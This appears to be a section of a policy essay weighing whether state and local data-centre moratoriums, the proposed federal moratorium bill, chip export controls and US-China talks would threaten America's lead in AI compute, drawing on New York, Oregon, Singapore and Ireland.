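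The industry seems to take seriously the possibility that limits will spread. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, said of New York's pause that the real worry "isn't New York specifically, it is the precedent" (Long and Webb, 2026, *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*).

There is some evidence that limits spread from one place to the next. Data Center Watch reports that Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota. Harpersville, Alabama, acted after developers approached its neighbours. When one community restricts data centres, developers look harder at those nearby, whose residents then have more reason to seek restrictions too. Some newer measures also last for years. Independence County, Arkansas, has barred data centres through 2031, citing its water supply.

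Still, the country is a long way from running out of places to build. Roughly 500 of its nearly 39,000 counties, municipalities and townships have a moratorium or ban, which is a little over 1%. Far fewer than 39,000 have suitable land near a strong power line, and nobody appears to have published the proportion of those that are closed, which is the figure that matters. An advocate who could show that proportion rising faster than developers find new sites would have a much better case for preemption than the count of bans provides.

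The collective-action argument is also compatible with letting some towns refuse. If the country needs, say, 300 large sites, it needs 300 willing hosts, and the other towns can refuse without affecting the race.

### What happened in Singapore and Dublin

Two governments have already tried pauses long enough to show their effects. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they were taking up scarce land and electricity and making its climate targets harder to meet. Data centres used about 7% of the country's electricity in 2020. The government lifted the pause in January 2022 because it also wanted to remain the region's digital hub, but it made applicants compete for new capacity. In 2023 it chose four, based on their efficiency and economic value, and allowed them about 80 megawatts in total. In 2024 it promised at least 300 megawatts more, on top of about 1,400 already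 running.

Meanwhile, developers turned to Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. Johor had around 10 megawatts of data centres in 2021 and more than a gigawatt in 2024, counting sites under construction or planned. It is close enough to serve users in Singapore with hardly any extra delay, and its land and power are cheaper.

Johor's boom is the standard example of relocation, but Singapore's limits explain only part of it. Most of the growth came after Singapore's pause had ended, when demand for AI had taken off, and Johor soon had plans for almost as much capacity as Singapore had built in decades. The pause and the rationing that followed pushed some projects to Johor, but cheap land and the AI boom brought many others that Singapore could never have housed. Johor then became selective too, and by late 2024 a state committee had rejected nearly a third of the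 applications it received, mainly to protect water and power supplies.

Ireland limited data centres through their grid connections. In 2021 its energy regulator told network companies to consider whether a new data centre would be in a congested area and could supply its own power. The grid operator, EirGrid, feared blackouts and then indicated that it would offer no new connections around Dublin until about 2028. Yet data centres' share of the country's metered electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, because companies that already had contracts kept building and filling their sites. The restriction mainly affected projects that would have come later.

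Some Irish developers turned to the gas network and planned their own power plants, while others looked outside Dublin or to other European cities. The loss is hard to measure, because a company that picks Madrid from the start never appears on an Irish list of cancelled projects. In December 2025 the regulator replaced the restrictions with conditions. A new data centre must have generation or storage that matches its demand, and after a transition period it must get 80% of its annual electricity from additional Irish renewables. Ireland depends heavily on taxes and jobs from American technology companies, and it did not want to turn them away indefinitely.

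Both countries lost some growth and replaced a pause with selective approval within a few years. For a small country, though, the nearest alternative site is often abroad, so Singapore is a better guide to a national moratorium than to a state or local one. Under a national moratorium, developers would look for sites in other countries, as they did in Johor, Malaysia, during Singapore's pause.

### Whether capacity abroad counts

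If limits pushed data centres abroad, the Persian Gulf would be the most likely destination. During a visit by Trump in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle plan to operate one gigawatt of it. Cheap energy, quick approvals and large amounts of state money were drawing American developers to the Gulf before most of the local bans in the United States existed, so those later bans can't be why they went.

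How much data-centre capacity abroad adds to an American lead depends on what the lead is for. If the aim is to win world markets, a data centre in Abu Dhabi that runs American models for customers in India is worth about as much as one in Ohio, and may serve them faster. Location matters far more if the aim is to reach AGI first, because the host government could seize the chips or steal the model's weights, as Aschenbrenner warned. The American armed forces would presumably want their most secret work done at home, even if electricity were cheaper in the Gulf.

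Ownership gives a company control only while the host government cooperates, because the host supplies the electricity and the police. Washington has some leverage, since it can refuse licences for the next generation of chips, but it can't recall chips already delivered.

Whether a Gulf campus adds to American-controlled compute depends again on which input is scarcest. If the United States is short of power but not chips, a campus in Abu Dhabi lets American companies run chips that would otherwise sit unused. If chips are the constraint, each one sent to the Gulf leaves one fewer for sites in Texas or Virginia. The Trump administration backs the Abu Dhabi campus as a way of spreading American technology, which makes sense only if capacity abroad has some value to the United States. In that case, a project that a limit drives overseas also keeps some of its value, though less than if it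 had moved to another state.

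## Are there other ways to protect a lead?

The race-to-build argument's fifth premise is that no option with fewer drawbacks than construction would protect the lead. Advocates rarely defend this premise. Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez challenge it in their national moratorium bill, which would pause construction in America but also stop American sales of AI hardware to any country without similar laws.

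### What the moratorium bill would do

Sanders announced the bill in March 2026. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors, according to her House office (*Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Daly thought the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber, and it will lapse when the present Congress ends in January.

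The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* classes a site of any size as an AI data centre if a company uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a term it does not define. It also covers any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or cools its hardware with liquid. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge objects that ordinary cloud and corporate data centres also have these features. AI made up only about a quarter of data centre work in 2025.

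The bill would halt new projects, projects already under way and the "upgrading" of existing AI data centres. The definition includes server racks, so a company probably couldn't put new chips into an old building, which a ban on construction alone would allow. Ocasio-Cortez's office describes a ban on "expansion", which may be narrower. On the strict reading, American AI compute would stop growing. Even if algorithms kept improving, a year of that would set the country back by about 170 days, which is nearly all of its lead over Chinese models.

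The moratorium has no end date. Congress would have to end it expressly, in laws that ensure three things:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release.
- Workers share in the gains from AI, through policies that prevent job losses and spread the companies' wealth.
- New data centres don't raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment. They receive no subsidies, create union jobs and need the consent of the communities they affect.

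Purser calls the list a "progressive policy grab bag". Each item would be hard to pass on its own, so the moratorium could easily last for years. The capacity premise is therefore strongest when applied to this bill.

### The ban on hardware exports

The bill's sponsors answer the China objection in Section 4, which would require the commerce secretary to block exports of chips, and of products containing them, for use in AI data centres or for training or running AI at scale. The ban would start on the day the bill became law and cover every country without laws comparable to the ones Congress must pass. America has no such laws yet, and probably no other country does either. The ban has no exception for allies or for American companies' own sites abroad.

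Purser expects a moratorium to push construction into other countries, as Singapore's pause did, and notes that data centre capacity in the Middle East may triple to 3.3 gigawatts within five years. Section 4 is a fairly good answer to that, if the government can enforce it, because a new building in Riyadh is of little use to OpenAI without new chips.

The ban would have a smaller direct effect on China, because China already can't buy the best American chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the most advanced American chip China could get, and that it had ordered few, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The indirect effect would be larger, because Chinese companies rent American chips in other countries and smugglers send chips through those countries. Both would suffer if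 those countries got no new supply.

The table shows how America's advantage in compute would shrink during a complete freeze. It starts from the rough estimates for the end of 2026, 31 million H100-equivalents in America and 3.5 million in China, a ratio of 8.9 to 1. China adds 2 million a year without section 4, but only 880,000 a year if section 4 is perfectly enforced, which is the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

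| Length of the freeze | Without section 4 | With section 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.6 to 1 | 7.1 to 1 |
| 3 years | 3.3 to 1 | 5.0 to 1 |
| 5 years | 2.3 to 1 | 3.9 to 1 |

The export ban would slow China, but by much less than the freeze would slow America. In the first year, the ban would cut the growth of China's compute from 57% to 25%. The freeze would stop the growth of America's compute, which at recent rates would have multiplied by 2.6. The ban also couldn't apply to Huawei's own factories. In Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario for Huawei, China's compute would pass America's frozen total in about 2031, and section 4 would hardly delay that.

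Enforcing the ban would depend on the countries it hurts. Taiwanese factories make Nvidia's chips, and South Korean companies supply most of the memory. The bill never mentions foreign-made goods. Existing American rules cover some chips made abroad with American technology, but the Commerce Department would have to extend them to almost every AI chip shipped from Taiwan, whatever its destination. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would have to cooperate while losing access to those chips for their own data centres, so they would have good reason to resist. Chip designers outside America would gain customers. People who worry about Britain's and the European Union's dependence on American compute already fear losing supply, and the ban would cause that loss.

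Section 4 also offers China little reason to change its laws. A country that met the conditions would escape the new ban, but the bill doesn't lift the older controls aimed at China. And the Chinese government, which allows no independent trade unions, is unlikely to adopt American union standards to buy chips.

### The sponsors' case and the replies

The moratorium's sponsors want to end the race. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Bernie Sanders's Senate office, 2026), they describe it as a contest over which country will first put hundreds of millions of people out of work or create an AI that ruins the Earth. On this view, nobody should want to win, and the stakes premise is a reason to stop.

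The bill cites the heads of four AI companies in support: Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Amodei and Altman. But Hassabis and Amodei were talking about a joint pause. Hassabis said he would back a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had paused too, and Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same. The bill would have America stop first and use export controls to put pressure on everyone else. In stag hunt terms, the sponsors are trying to make the rival's restraint more likely, but by the figures above they would only partly succeed.

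The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* gives a different reason for a national limit, which is that developers can get around local opposition by moving. It cites a project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line. Because projects can relocate, local bans do little harm to America's position in the race, but they are also less useful to people who share a power grid or a river with the next county. A national moratorium would protect those people better, but it would do more harm to America's position.

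In Tageblatt's *Was für eine Atempause beim Bau von Rechenzentren spricht* (2026), the economist Raghuram Rajan also argues for a pause in construction. He observes that AI can solve famous mathematical problems while his bank still has no reliable chatbot for a failed money transfer. Most companies are adopting AI slowly. If that is right, a short pause in building would do little harm to most of the economy for now, though it would still delay the laboratories working on the next models.

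Critics on the left and right think a moratorium is aimed at the wrong thing. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) calls blocking data centres a "tempting shortcut" that won't bring democratic control of the technology. The libertarian Cato Institute calls a moratorium a "misguided policy sledgehammer" that could fail to solve the resource problems behind it. Purser asks what Congress would do with the extra time, and would rather have a public institute with the power to test frontier models, protection for whistleblowers, and stricter chip controls. The sponsors could reply that Congress has had years to pass such laws, and that companies would lobby for the laws if they couldn't build until Congress passed them. This is a fair point about bargaining, but the bill makes demands about union contracts and electricity bills as well as safety, and every extra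 demand makes a long freeze more likely.

### Chip controls without limits on building

America could also protect its lead by keeping chips from China while it continues to build. The relevant measure is the ratio of American to Chinese compute, and because China's total is so much smaller, each chip there changes the ratio more. At 31 million H100-equivalents to 3.5 million, keeping one out of China does about as much for the ratio as adding nine in the United States. Matching the effect of keeping out 100,000 would take roughly 1.4 gigawatts of new American data centres as efficient as the New Carlisle campus.

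By the low estimate, the projects that Heatmap Pro counted as cancelled in 2026 came to 5 gigawatts, enough to power 3.2 million H100-equivalents. By the same calculation, losing that capacity worsens the ratio as much as letting China have 360,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than half the number of chips that Washington had approved for sale to China by May. By the high estimate of 40 gigawatts, the cancellations would matter more than those sales, but that estimate is probably much too high.

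Washington has since moved towards stricter controls. It announced further limits on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Critics of controls say they push China to become self-sufficient, a view that Asia Times (2026) describes as the consensus among Chinese commentators. Purser accepts that controls help America keep its lead in the short run, but thinks that using them for long makes China become more efficient and build its own supply chain faster. This is plausible for the 2030s, but for the next few years Huawei's shortage of memory limits what extra effort can achieve. Selling chips to China doesn't obviously prevent self-sufficiency, since Bessent attributed the country's few H200 orders to its wish to build its own chips.

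Chip controls have other limits. They don't stop Chinese developers from learning from American models' outputs or stealing their weights. They are also a poor substitute for construction if the aim is to win world markets, because selling chips abroad is part of that aim. Advocates of building can argue that America should both restrict chips and build data centres, and it probably should if it wants the longest possible lead. But a licensing decision in Washington can change the ratio of American to Chinese computing power more than hundreds of zoning votes can, so the race gives the federal government a much stronger reason to be strict about chips than to overrule a town with serious objections to a data centre.

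### Talking to China

An agreement between the United States and China to slow down together could also keep China from pulling ahead. Sanders argued for cooperation at the Capitol on 29 April 2026, on a panel with Max Tegmark of MIT and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. Two Chinese researchers, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, joined by video.

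In the discussion transcribed in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Zeng said there was still no scientific evidence that anyone could keep superintelligence safe, and that completely safe AI might be mathematically impossible. Xue wanted to drop the "inaccurate narrative" of an American race with China, because a newcomer with a disruptive idea could overtake both countries' companies. Xue thought international efforts had been fragmented, partly because AI changes faster than the rules for it and partly because of geopolitical rivalry. Xue proposed "safe zones" where the two countries could work on shared standards and technical protocols despite that rivalry.

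Neither Chinese speaker proposed a freeze on data centres in his remarks, and neither could have committed Beijing to one. The panel showed that respected Chinese researchers share some American worries, which is useful but far short of an agreement. The reaction in Washington was hostile. The Washington Post's editorial board called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy, and Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was another country setting the global standard. Sanders answered that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists could sit down with each other, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026).

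Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. In May they agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that, before their September meeting in Washington, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Xi nevertheless urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

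The September meeting produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House now calls "super intelligence", and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

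Bessent hoped to exchange standards for testing large models at the third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). Afterwards, Trump said that the two leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, and that he wouldn't allow strong regulations to suppress the technology. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how this will work.

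None of these announcements limits compute, construction or the pace of development, but Beijing's public language has become more alarmed. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the difficulties of governing AI worldwide. It warned that the most capable models were beginning to escape human control and that a runaway acceleration of AI might endanger humanity's survival. The essay weakens the claim that Chinese leaders would never discuss a halt to building, although it isn't an offer to stop.

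### Whether a pause could be checked

Large construction sites are easy to see from space, as Epoch AI's satellite images of Huawei's Horinger campus show. One secret campus of that size, with 81,000 H100-equivalents, would add only about 2% to China's compute. To double its compute by cheating, China would need about 43 such campuses, drawing more than 7 gigawatts in total, and it could hardly hide them all.

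An agreement that paused only construction would restrain America more than China. About a quarter of the racks in the zone around Horinger are reportedly unused, so China could install many more chips without any construction, while American companies have less spare power. A fair agreement would have to limit chips, which are much harder to count than buildings because they don't appear in satellite images. Each country would need inspectors inside the other's data centres or reliable records from the chip factories. The moratorium bill gives the energy secretary powers to inspect American sites and subpoena their owners. A treaty would need similar powers in Inner Mongolia, and Huawei would presumably object to them.

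If Katzke and Futerman's scores for the stag hunt are right, a country needs only a little trust that its rival will hold back, so inspections don't have to be perfect. If it must instead be more than two-thirds sure, weak inspections might not be enough.

A bigger obstacle is that Beijing would probably refuse a freeze because it would favour America too much. A freeze would lock in a compute advantage of about nine to one. It would also lengthen the American lead in time, because the follower catches up more slowly when nobody's compute is growing. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a follower with a fifth of the leader's compute is seven months behind. If only algorithms improve, it is ln(5) / ln(3) = 1.46 years behind, or about 18 months. By this rough formula, a verified joint freeze might protect the lead better than building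 does. But Beijing would probably want something in return for agreeing, such as access to better chips, and that would shrink the lead again.

### Building under conditions

Governments can also let companies build if they meet certain conditions. The industry and its critics propose many similar conditions. A data centre executive writing in Fortune (2026) opposes blanket moratoriums, but says communities should expect developers to pay for the substations and power lines they need, be open about water use and stay accountable after construction. Nicol Turner Lee and Darrell West of Brookings also prefer conditions to bans. They want more transparency, binding protection for electricity customers, and community benefit agreements, which are contracts in which a developer promises a community specific benefits.

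The main dispute is over enforcement. The largest technology companies have pledged to cover their own power and grid costs, but Sanders replied that voters need more than voluntary assurances. A law with the same terms would also bind developers that never signed the pledge, and it would still apply when those terms became expensive to meet.

Such a law would probably reduce compute only slightly. Suppose a developer has to build its own gas plant at $2.5 billion a gigawatt, with 70% more capacity than the site needs, which is the top of the IEA's range. The plant would add $4.25 billion, or 8.5%, to the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, which is about $50 billion. On a fixed budget, the developer would build about 8% less. If the whole country built 8% less, the delay would be about a month at the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year. The real effect should be smaller, because a developer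 without its own plant would have to buy electricity. Disclosing water use would cost almost nothing.

The delay a condition causes can be a bigger burden than the expense it adds. Gas turbines take years to arrive, so a rule that every data centre must bring its own power could hold up a site that already had a grid connection. Letting the developer choose between supplying its own power and paying the full cost of grid power would avoid that delay. Some conditions amount to bans. A data centre that runs on gas could hardly meet the moratorium bill's requirement not to worsen climate change, and most of the on-site power developers are now planning is gas.

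The race-to-build argument therefore counts against conditions only as far as they prevent or delay construction. It is a weak objection to requiring developers to disclose information or pay for the grid, but a stronger one to requiring equipment nobody can deliver before 2029, or to a local veto if too few places say yes. It can even favour conditions. About half the projects that met opposition in 2026 were cancelled, so a developer that wins a town's consent by paying its own costs may start building sooner than one that has to fight for a permit.

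## State pauses, local votes and attempts to override them

Within a day of New York's pause on permits for large data centres, President Trump and Senator Fetterman both warned that it would help China. Oregon announced a similar pause three months later, and the reported objections were about money and the governor's powers.

### New York's bill and Executive Order 62

According to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act on 4 June 2026, before the governor acted. The bill would impose a one-year pause on state permits for new data centres with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more. It would also put large data centres in their own classes of electricity and water customers, so that regulators could charge them separately.

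Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat up for re-election that year, had said that municipalities should decide the matter, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*. On 14 July, instead of signing the bill, she issued Executive Order 62, which imposed a narrower pause. The law firm Foley & Lardner reports that one of her staff called the bill complicated and said an order was the fastest way to act while talks with the legislature continued. *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, compares the two measures.

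| | Legislature's bill | Executive Order 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Size at which the pause applies | 20 megawatts | 50 megawatts |
| Length of the pause | One year | Until the state finishes an environmental study |
| Projects that escape it | Those already under construction when the law takes effect | Those whose permit applications the state had declared complete before 14 July |
| Other duties | Renewable energy and labour rules from 5 megawatts, and payments to host communities | Guidance for towns that negotiate benefits with developers |

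Both measures exempt facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. Empire AI, the state's own research computing consortium, is exempt too.

The order covers only certain permits from the Department of Environmental Conservation, those it has discretion to refuse, though news reports often describe the order as a halt to construction. Towns can still issue their own permits, and a project that needs nothing from the department can go ahead. A developer can also avoid the order by keeping a project just under 50 megawatts, but this is risky because Hochul and the legislature may yet agree on a lower threshold.

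Hochul said the pause would last up to a year, but the order has no fixed deadline, according to Foley & Lardner. The pause ends when another agency, the Department of Public Service, has held a public hearing and completed a study of data centres' effects on energy, water, air and noise. The governor's pause covers fewer projects than the legislature's, but it could last longer. The campaign group Food & Water Watch originally proposed about three years and hopes the state will extend the pause. The length of the pause matters more to the race than the threshold does, because a developer can wait a year for state permits while it waits for grid equipment, but probably can't wait three.

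*Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the legislature's bill was still awaiting Governor Hochul's decision on 2 September. Later that month, Hochul added requirements on transparency, safety and incident reporting (Hallum, 2026, *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York*). Her critics had told her to drop the pause two months earlier.

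### What the critics said about China and about money

Trump responded on 15 July with a post that was mostly about money. He called data centres "Money Machines" and "LIQUID GOLD" for the states that build them, and said that Arizona, Florida, Texas and Alabama would court the companies New York turned away, Reuters reported. He also warned that the pause risked losing ground in AI to China and other countries.

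*New York's AI data center pause sparks warnings US could lose ground* (Bennett, 2026) reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the pause "backwards" and Fetterman warned that "China wins". The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) retold the story in *美国议员警告：这么干，让中国赢了* (2026). Its headline leads with the warning about China, but in its account Wright's own argument was about electricity. He said that large data centres bring investment in power supply and so lower bills in the end, and he blamed New York's high prices on Democratic green energy policies.

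Mark McManus, who heads the United Association, a union of plumbers and pipefitters, also criticised New York's pause, saying it "kills good-paying union jobs". The hedge fund manager Dan Loeb predicted that billions of dollars of investment and thousands of jobs would go to Republican states, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

| Critic | On China | On jobs, taxes or electricity |
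|---|---|---|
| Trump | The pause risks ceding ground in AI | Jobs and tax revenue will go to other states |
| Wright | Nothing reported | Data centres lower electricity bills in the end |
| Fetterman | "China wins" | Nothing reported |
| Representative Josh Gottheimer | A blanket moratorium would "hand AI over to China" | Nothing reported |
| McManus | Nothing reported | The pause destroys union jobs |
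| Loeb | Nothing reported | Investment and jobs will go to Republican states |

The three critics who brought up China all hold national office, while those closest to the building work talked about jobs. Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat and co-chair of his party's House commission on AI, was explaining to Long and Webb why he still opposed a national pause, so his remark wasn't strictly about New York. New Jersey could gain some of the projects that New York delays.

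Fetterman's remark depends on the capacity premise, and New York offers little support for it. The New York and New Jersey market had 657 megawatts of data centres in operation at the end of 2025, according to figures from the property company Cushman & Wakefield published in Inside Climate News. Virginia had 11,275, about 17 times as much. Losing every project in New York's interconnection queue would set the country back by about four weeks, and the country is unlikely to lose them all, since Trump himself has listed states eager to take them.

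Hochul replied to Trump that if data centres were liquid gold, New Yorkers deserved more than scraps (Stan, 2026, *Trump calls New York’s data centre pause a ‘terrible decision’*). She also said that communities that power AI should share in the earnings. The next day she discussed the order with elected officials, nonprofit leaders and residents at the state Capitol (King, 2026, *Hochul pushes back as Trump blasts her data center moratorium*).

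In her reported replies, the governor didn't address the China argument or dispute the stakes. She told a Bloomberg podcast that she understood AI's importance and expected it to create great value. She said she wanted to use the pause to deal with complaints about energy costs and to give companies clear rules. According to Bloomberg, wholesale electricity around Buffalo cost 197% more in 2025 than five years earlier. Data centres are only one possible cause, but a governor facing re-election had to answer for the bills either way.

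The sharpest criticism of the order's substance came from people who wanted it to go further. Eric Wood of the New York Public Interest Research Group called it a halfway point between the technology industry and Hochul's constituents. The only reason her staff gave for choosing an order was speed, though the higher threshold could be read as a concession to the race argument.

### Moratorium bills in other states

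Legislators in 15 states had introduced moratorium bills by mid-July 2026, according to figures from the National Conference of State Legislatures that Long and Webb cite. Only the bills in Maine and New York had reached a governor, and neither governor had signed.

Governor Janet Mills vetoed Maine's pause bill because it didn't exempt one locally popular project. Her objection was about one town's economy, and it implies that she might have signed the bill with that exemption. Anyone who thought the pause would give China the lead in AI would have opposed it even then.

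In the other 13 states, the bills had not reached a governor. Committees usually give no official reason for letting a bill die, so some legislators there may have been persuaded by the China argument, or by a utility, a building union or a county that wanted the tax revenue. Most bills on any subject fail, so 13 stalled bills are weak evidence for any of these explanations.

Support for a pause does not reliably follow party lines. Representative Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, supported one for her state. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, whom Long and Webb describe as one of the most powerful moderate Democrats in the House, endorsed a national moratorium in June. Most Republicans in Congress preferred the companies' voluntary pledge to pay for their own power, partly because they didn't want to give China an edge.

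Some in the industry seemed to doubt that warnings would be enough. Caleb Max, who runs the National Artificial Intelligence Association, said things would "get a lot worse" unless the industry recognised the problem and started solving it. Darrell West of Brookings called New York a "trendsetter state" and expected others to follow, as Oregon did in October.

### Oregon

Governor Tina Kotek of Oregon, a Democrat who was also running for re-election, moved in stages towards a pause. At first she supported local moratoriums and ended a plan for a data centre on state land in Salem, but said the state "lacks authority to enact a statewide moratorium", according to her office.

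On 8 September, Oregon Governor Kotek told every state agency to stop work on unapproved requests to buy, lease or cross state land for data centres. The pause lasts until 1 July 2027 unless the governor or legislature acts sooner, according to the Oregon Governor's Office's *Governor Kotek Pauses Work on Requests for State Land*. At a rally of several hundred people that day, she said she wanted the legislature to pass a statewide moratorium in 2027, according to Willamette Week's *Kotek Pauses All Consideration of State Land for Data Centers* (2026).

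That order did not affect developers on private land, but Kotek's next one did. In a letter on 9 October, she told the director of the state's Department of Environmental Quality to pause air and water pollution permits for new or expanding data centres until July. Most very large data centres can't be built without those permits, according to OPB's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026). Cities that wanted to change their own wastewater permits to serve a data centre also had to wait. Kotek said the pause would give her time to study an advisory committee's recommendations before the legislature met.

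The department still works on draft permits until they are ready for public comment, so a developer whose application is at an early stage may lose much less than nine months.

Amazon, which has more than a dozen very large data centres in two eastern Oregon counties, said it was disappointed by the pause. An executive warned that the state could lose thousands of jobs and billions of dollars of planned investment, and complained that Kotek hadn't consulted the affected workers, businesses and towns.

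The city of Umatilla went further and declared an emergency on 20 October, citing "the threat of widespread financial loss". Five of the six council members voted for it, according to Heatmap News' *A First-Of-Its-Kind State of Emergency* (2026). Heatmap News knew of no earlier case of a town declaring an emergency over a state's pause. Umatilla has more than 20 data centre projects running or under development, around a fifth of Oregon's total. Oregon law lists financial loss among the grounds for a local emergency, so the council had a legal reason as well as a political one to describe the harm as financial.

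The city estimated its losses at $2.5 million a year in tax payments and $12 million in water infrastructure, among other contributions. Staff told the council that the city's reserves were healthy, but that the pause could complicate borrowing for a new police station. At the meeting, reported in OPB's *Oregon counties, cities say data center moratorium could cost them millions* (2026), resident Mary Cahill asked whether the town relied too much on the industry's money. Officials in Hillsboro, the state's main technology hub, instead welcomed the effort to slow and regulate construction.

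On 11 November the city and Umatilla County asked a court to make the department process permits again. They argue that Kotek exceeded her authority by stopping a whole category of permits without amending, suspending or repealing any of the department's rules. Her earlier statement that the state lacked authority for a moratorium may make the pause harder to defend, though pausing permits isn't quite the same as banning construction. In their petition, they say that more than $1.2 billion of further private investment is at risk, according to OPB's *Eastern Oregon governments petition court to lift Kotek’s data center pause* (2026).

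None of these reported objections mentions China, although somebody may well have raised it elsewhere in the dispute. Chinese computing power is irrelevant to a judge deciding whether a governor followed the state's rules, and Amazon presumably thinks that people near its sites care more about jobs.

The race is also a weak argument for Umatilla because the loss would be small nationally, though the same investment may be worth years of revenue to a small city. At the $50 billion a gigawatt implied by Stargate's plan, $1.2 billion would pay for 24 megawatts. If the sum leaves out the chips and the price is nearer $6 billion a gigawatt, it would pay for 200 megawatts. Even 200 megawatts is only about 0.12% of the 167 gigawatts projected for the country in 2030, and by the formula used earlier for lost capacity, losing it would set the United States back by less than half a day.

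Oregon as a whole matters more than Umatilla. Cushman & Wakefield ranks Portland among the bigger American markets and New York near the bottom of the top dozen. If warnings about China increased with the amount of compute at risk, there should have been at least as many in Oregon as in New York.

Non-disclosure agreements with Amazon may also help explain local officials' enthusiasm. Through records requests, the nonprofit Oregon Rural Action found that the city, the county and seven other local governments had signed them. The agreements renew automatically every three years and bind the signatories for five years after they end. They make the figures for Umatilla's losses hard for residents to check, though they don't show that the losses are imaginary.

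### Could Washington override the limits?

Trump urged Hochul to change course. He couldn't order her to, because a president needs a federal statute to override a state's permitting rules, and Congress hasn't passed one for data centres.

Congress could probably override a state pause on data centre construction. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law and lets Congress regulate interstate commerce, which easily covers a building that serves customers in every state. But in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) the Supreme Court held that Congress can't simply forbid a state legislature to pass a law. Congress has to regulate private parties, for instance by giving developers a right to build on stated terms, which would override conflicting state rules. It also can't make New York's officials run a federal permit programme.

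The Natural Gas Act is the stronger of two models available to Congress. It lets a company with a federal certificate build an interstate pipeline despite local zoning and force landowners to sell. Even so, New York's environment department held up the Constitution pipeline in 2016 by refusing a water-quality certificate, which another federal law allows states to do. A law that overrode only zoning would leave Hochul's and Kotek's pauses in place, because both rest on environmental permits.

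The milder model is the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Towns still decide where mobile phone masts go, but they can't keep a service out altogether, and they must decide within a reasonable time and give written reasons backed by evidence. In 2018 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that moratoriums on telecoms construction generally violate the act, and a federal appeals court upheld that ruling in 2020. A similar law for data centres would let a town reject a site next to a school, but it would probably not let the town stop accepting applications for a year while it wrote a zoning code.

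If the combined effect of hundreds of limits on construction threatens the American lead in AI, a deadline for decisions would remove much of the delay while still letting towns refuse data centres. Full federal siting would also take away towns' power to refuse. To justify that, an advocate would need evidence on sites closed to development, which nobody has yet published.

Federal attempts to preempt state laws have mostly concerned rules on AI models. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulated AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. Trump tried again on 11 December 2025 with an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. The order also directed officials to draft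 a law preempting state rules, but the draft should not override state laws on data centre infrastructure, except through general permitting reforms. The White House's March 2026 recommendations to Congress likewise left states their zoning power over where AI infrastructure goes.

Although the administration argues forcefully that America must build data centres to beat China, it chose to leave local control of sites alone, at least until the spring of 2026. The most likely reason is that many Republican voters dislike data centres and many Republican legislators have spent their careers defending local control.

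Federal officials can also limit what states and towns can block, for example by offering developers federal land. In October 2025 Wright asked federal energy regulators to write national rules for connecting customers with loads above 20 megawatts to the interstate grid. Such rules could shorten the wait for power, but they wouldn't override a county's refusal to zone land for a project.

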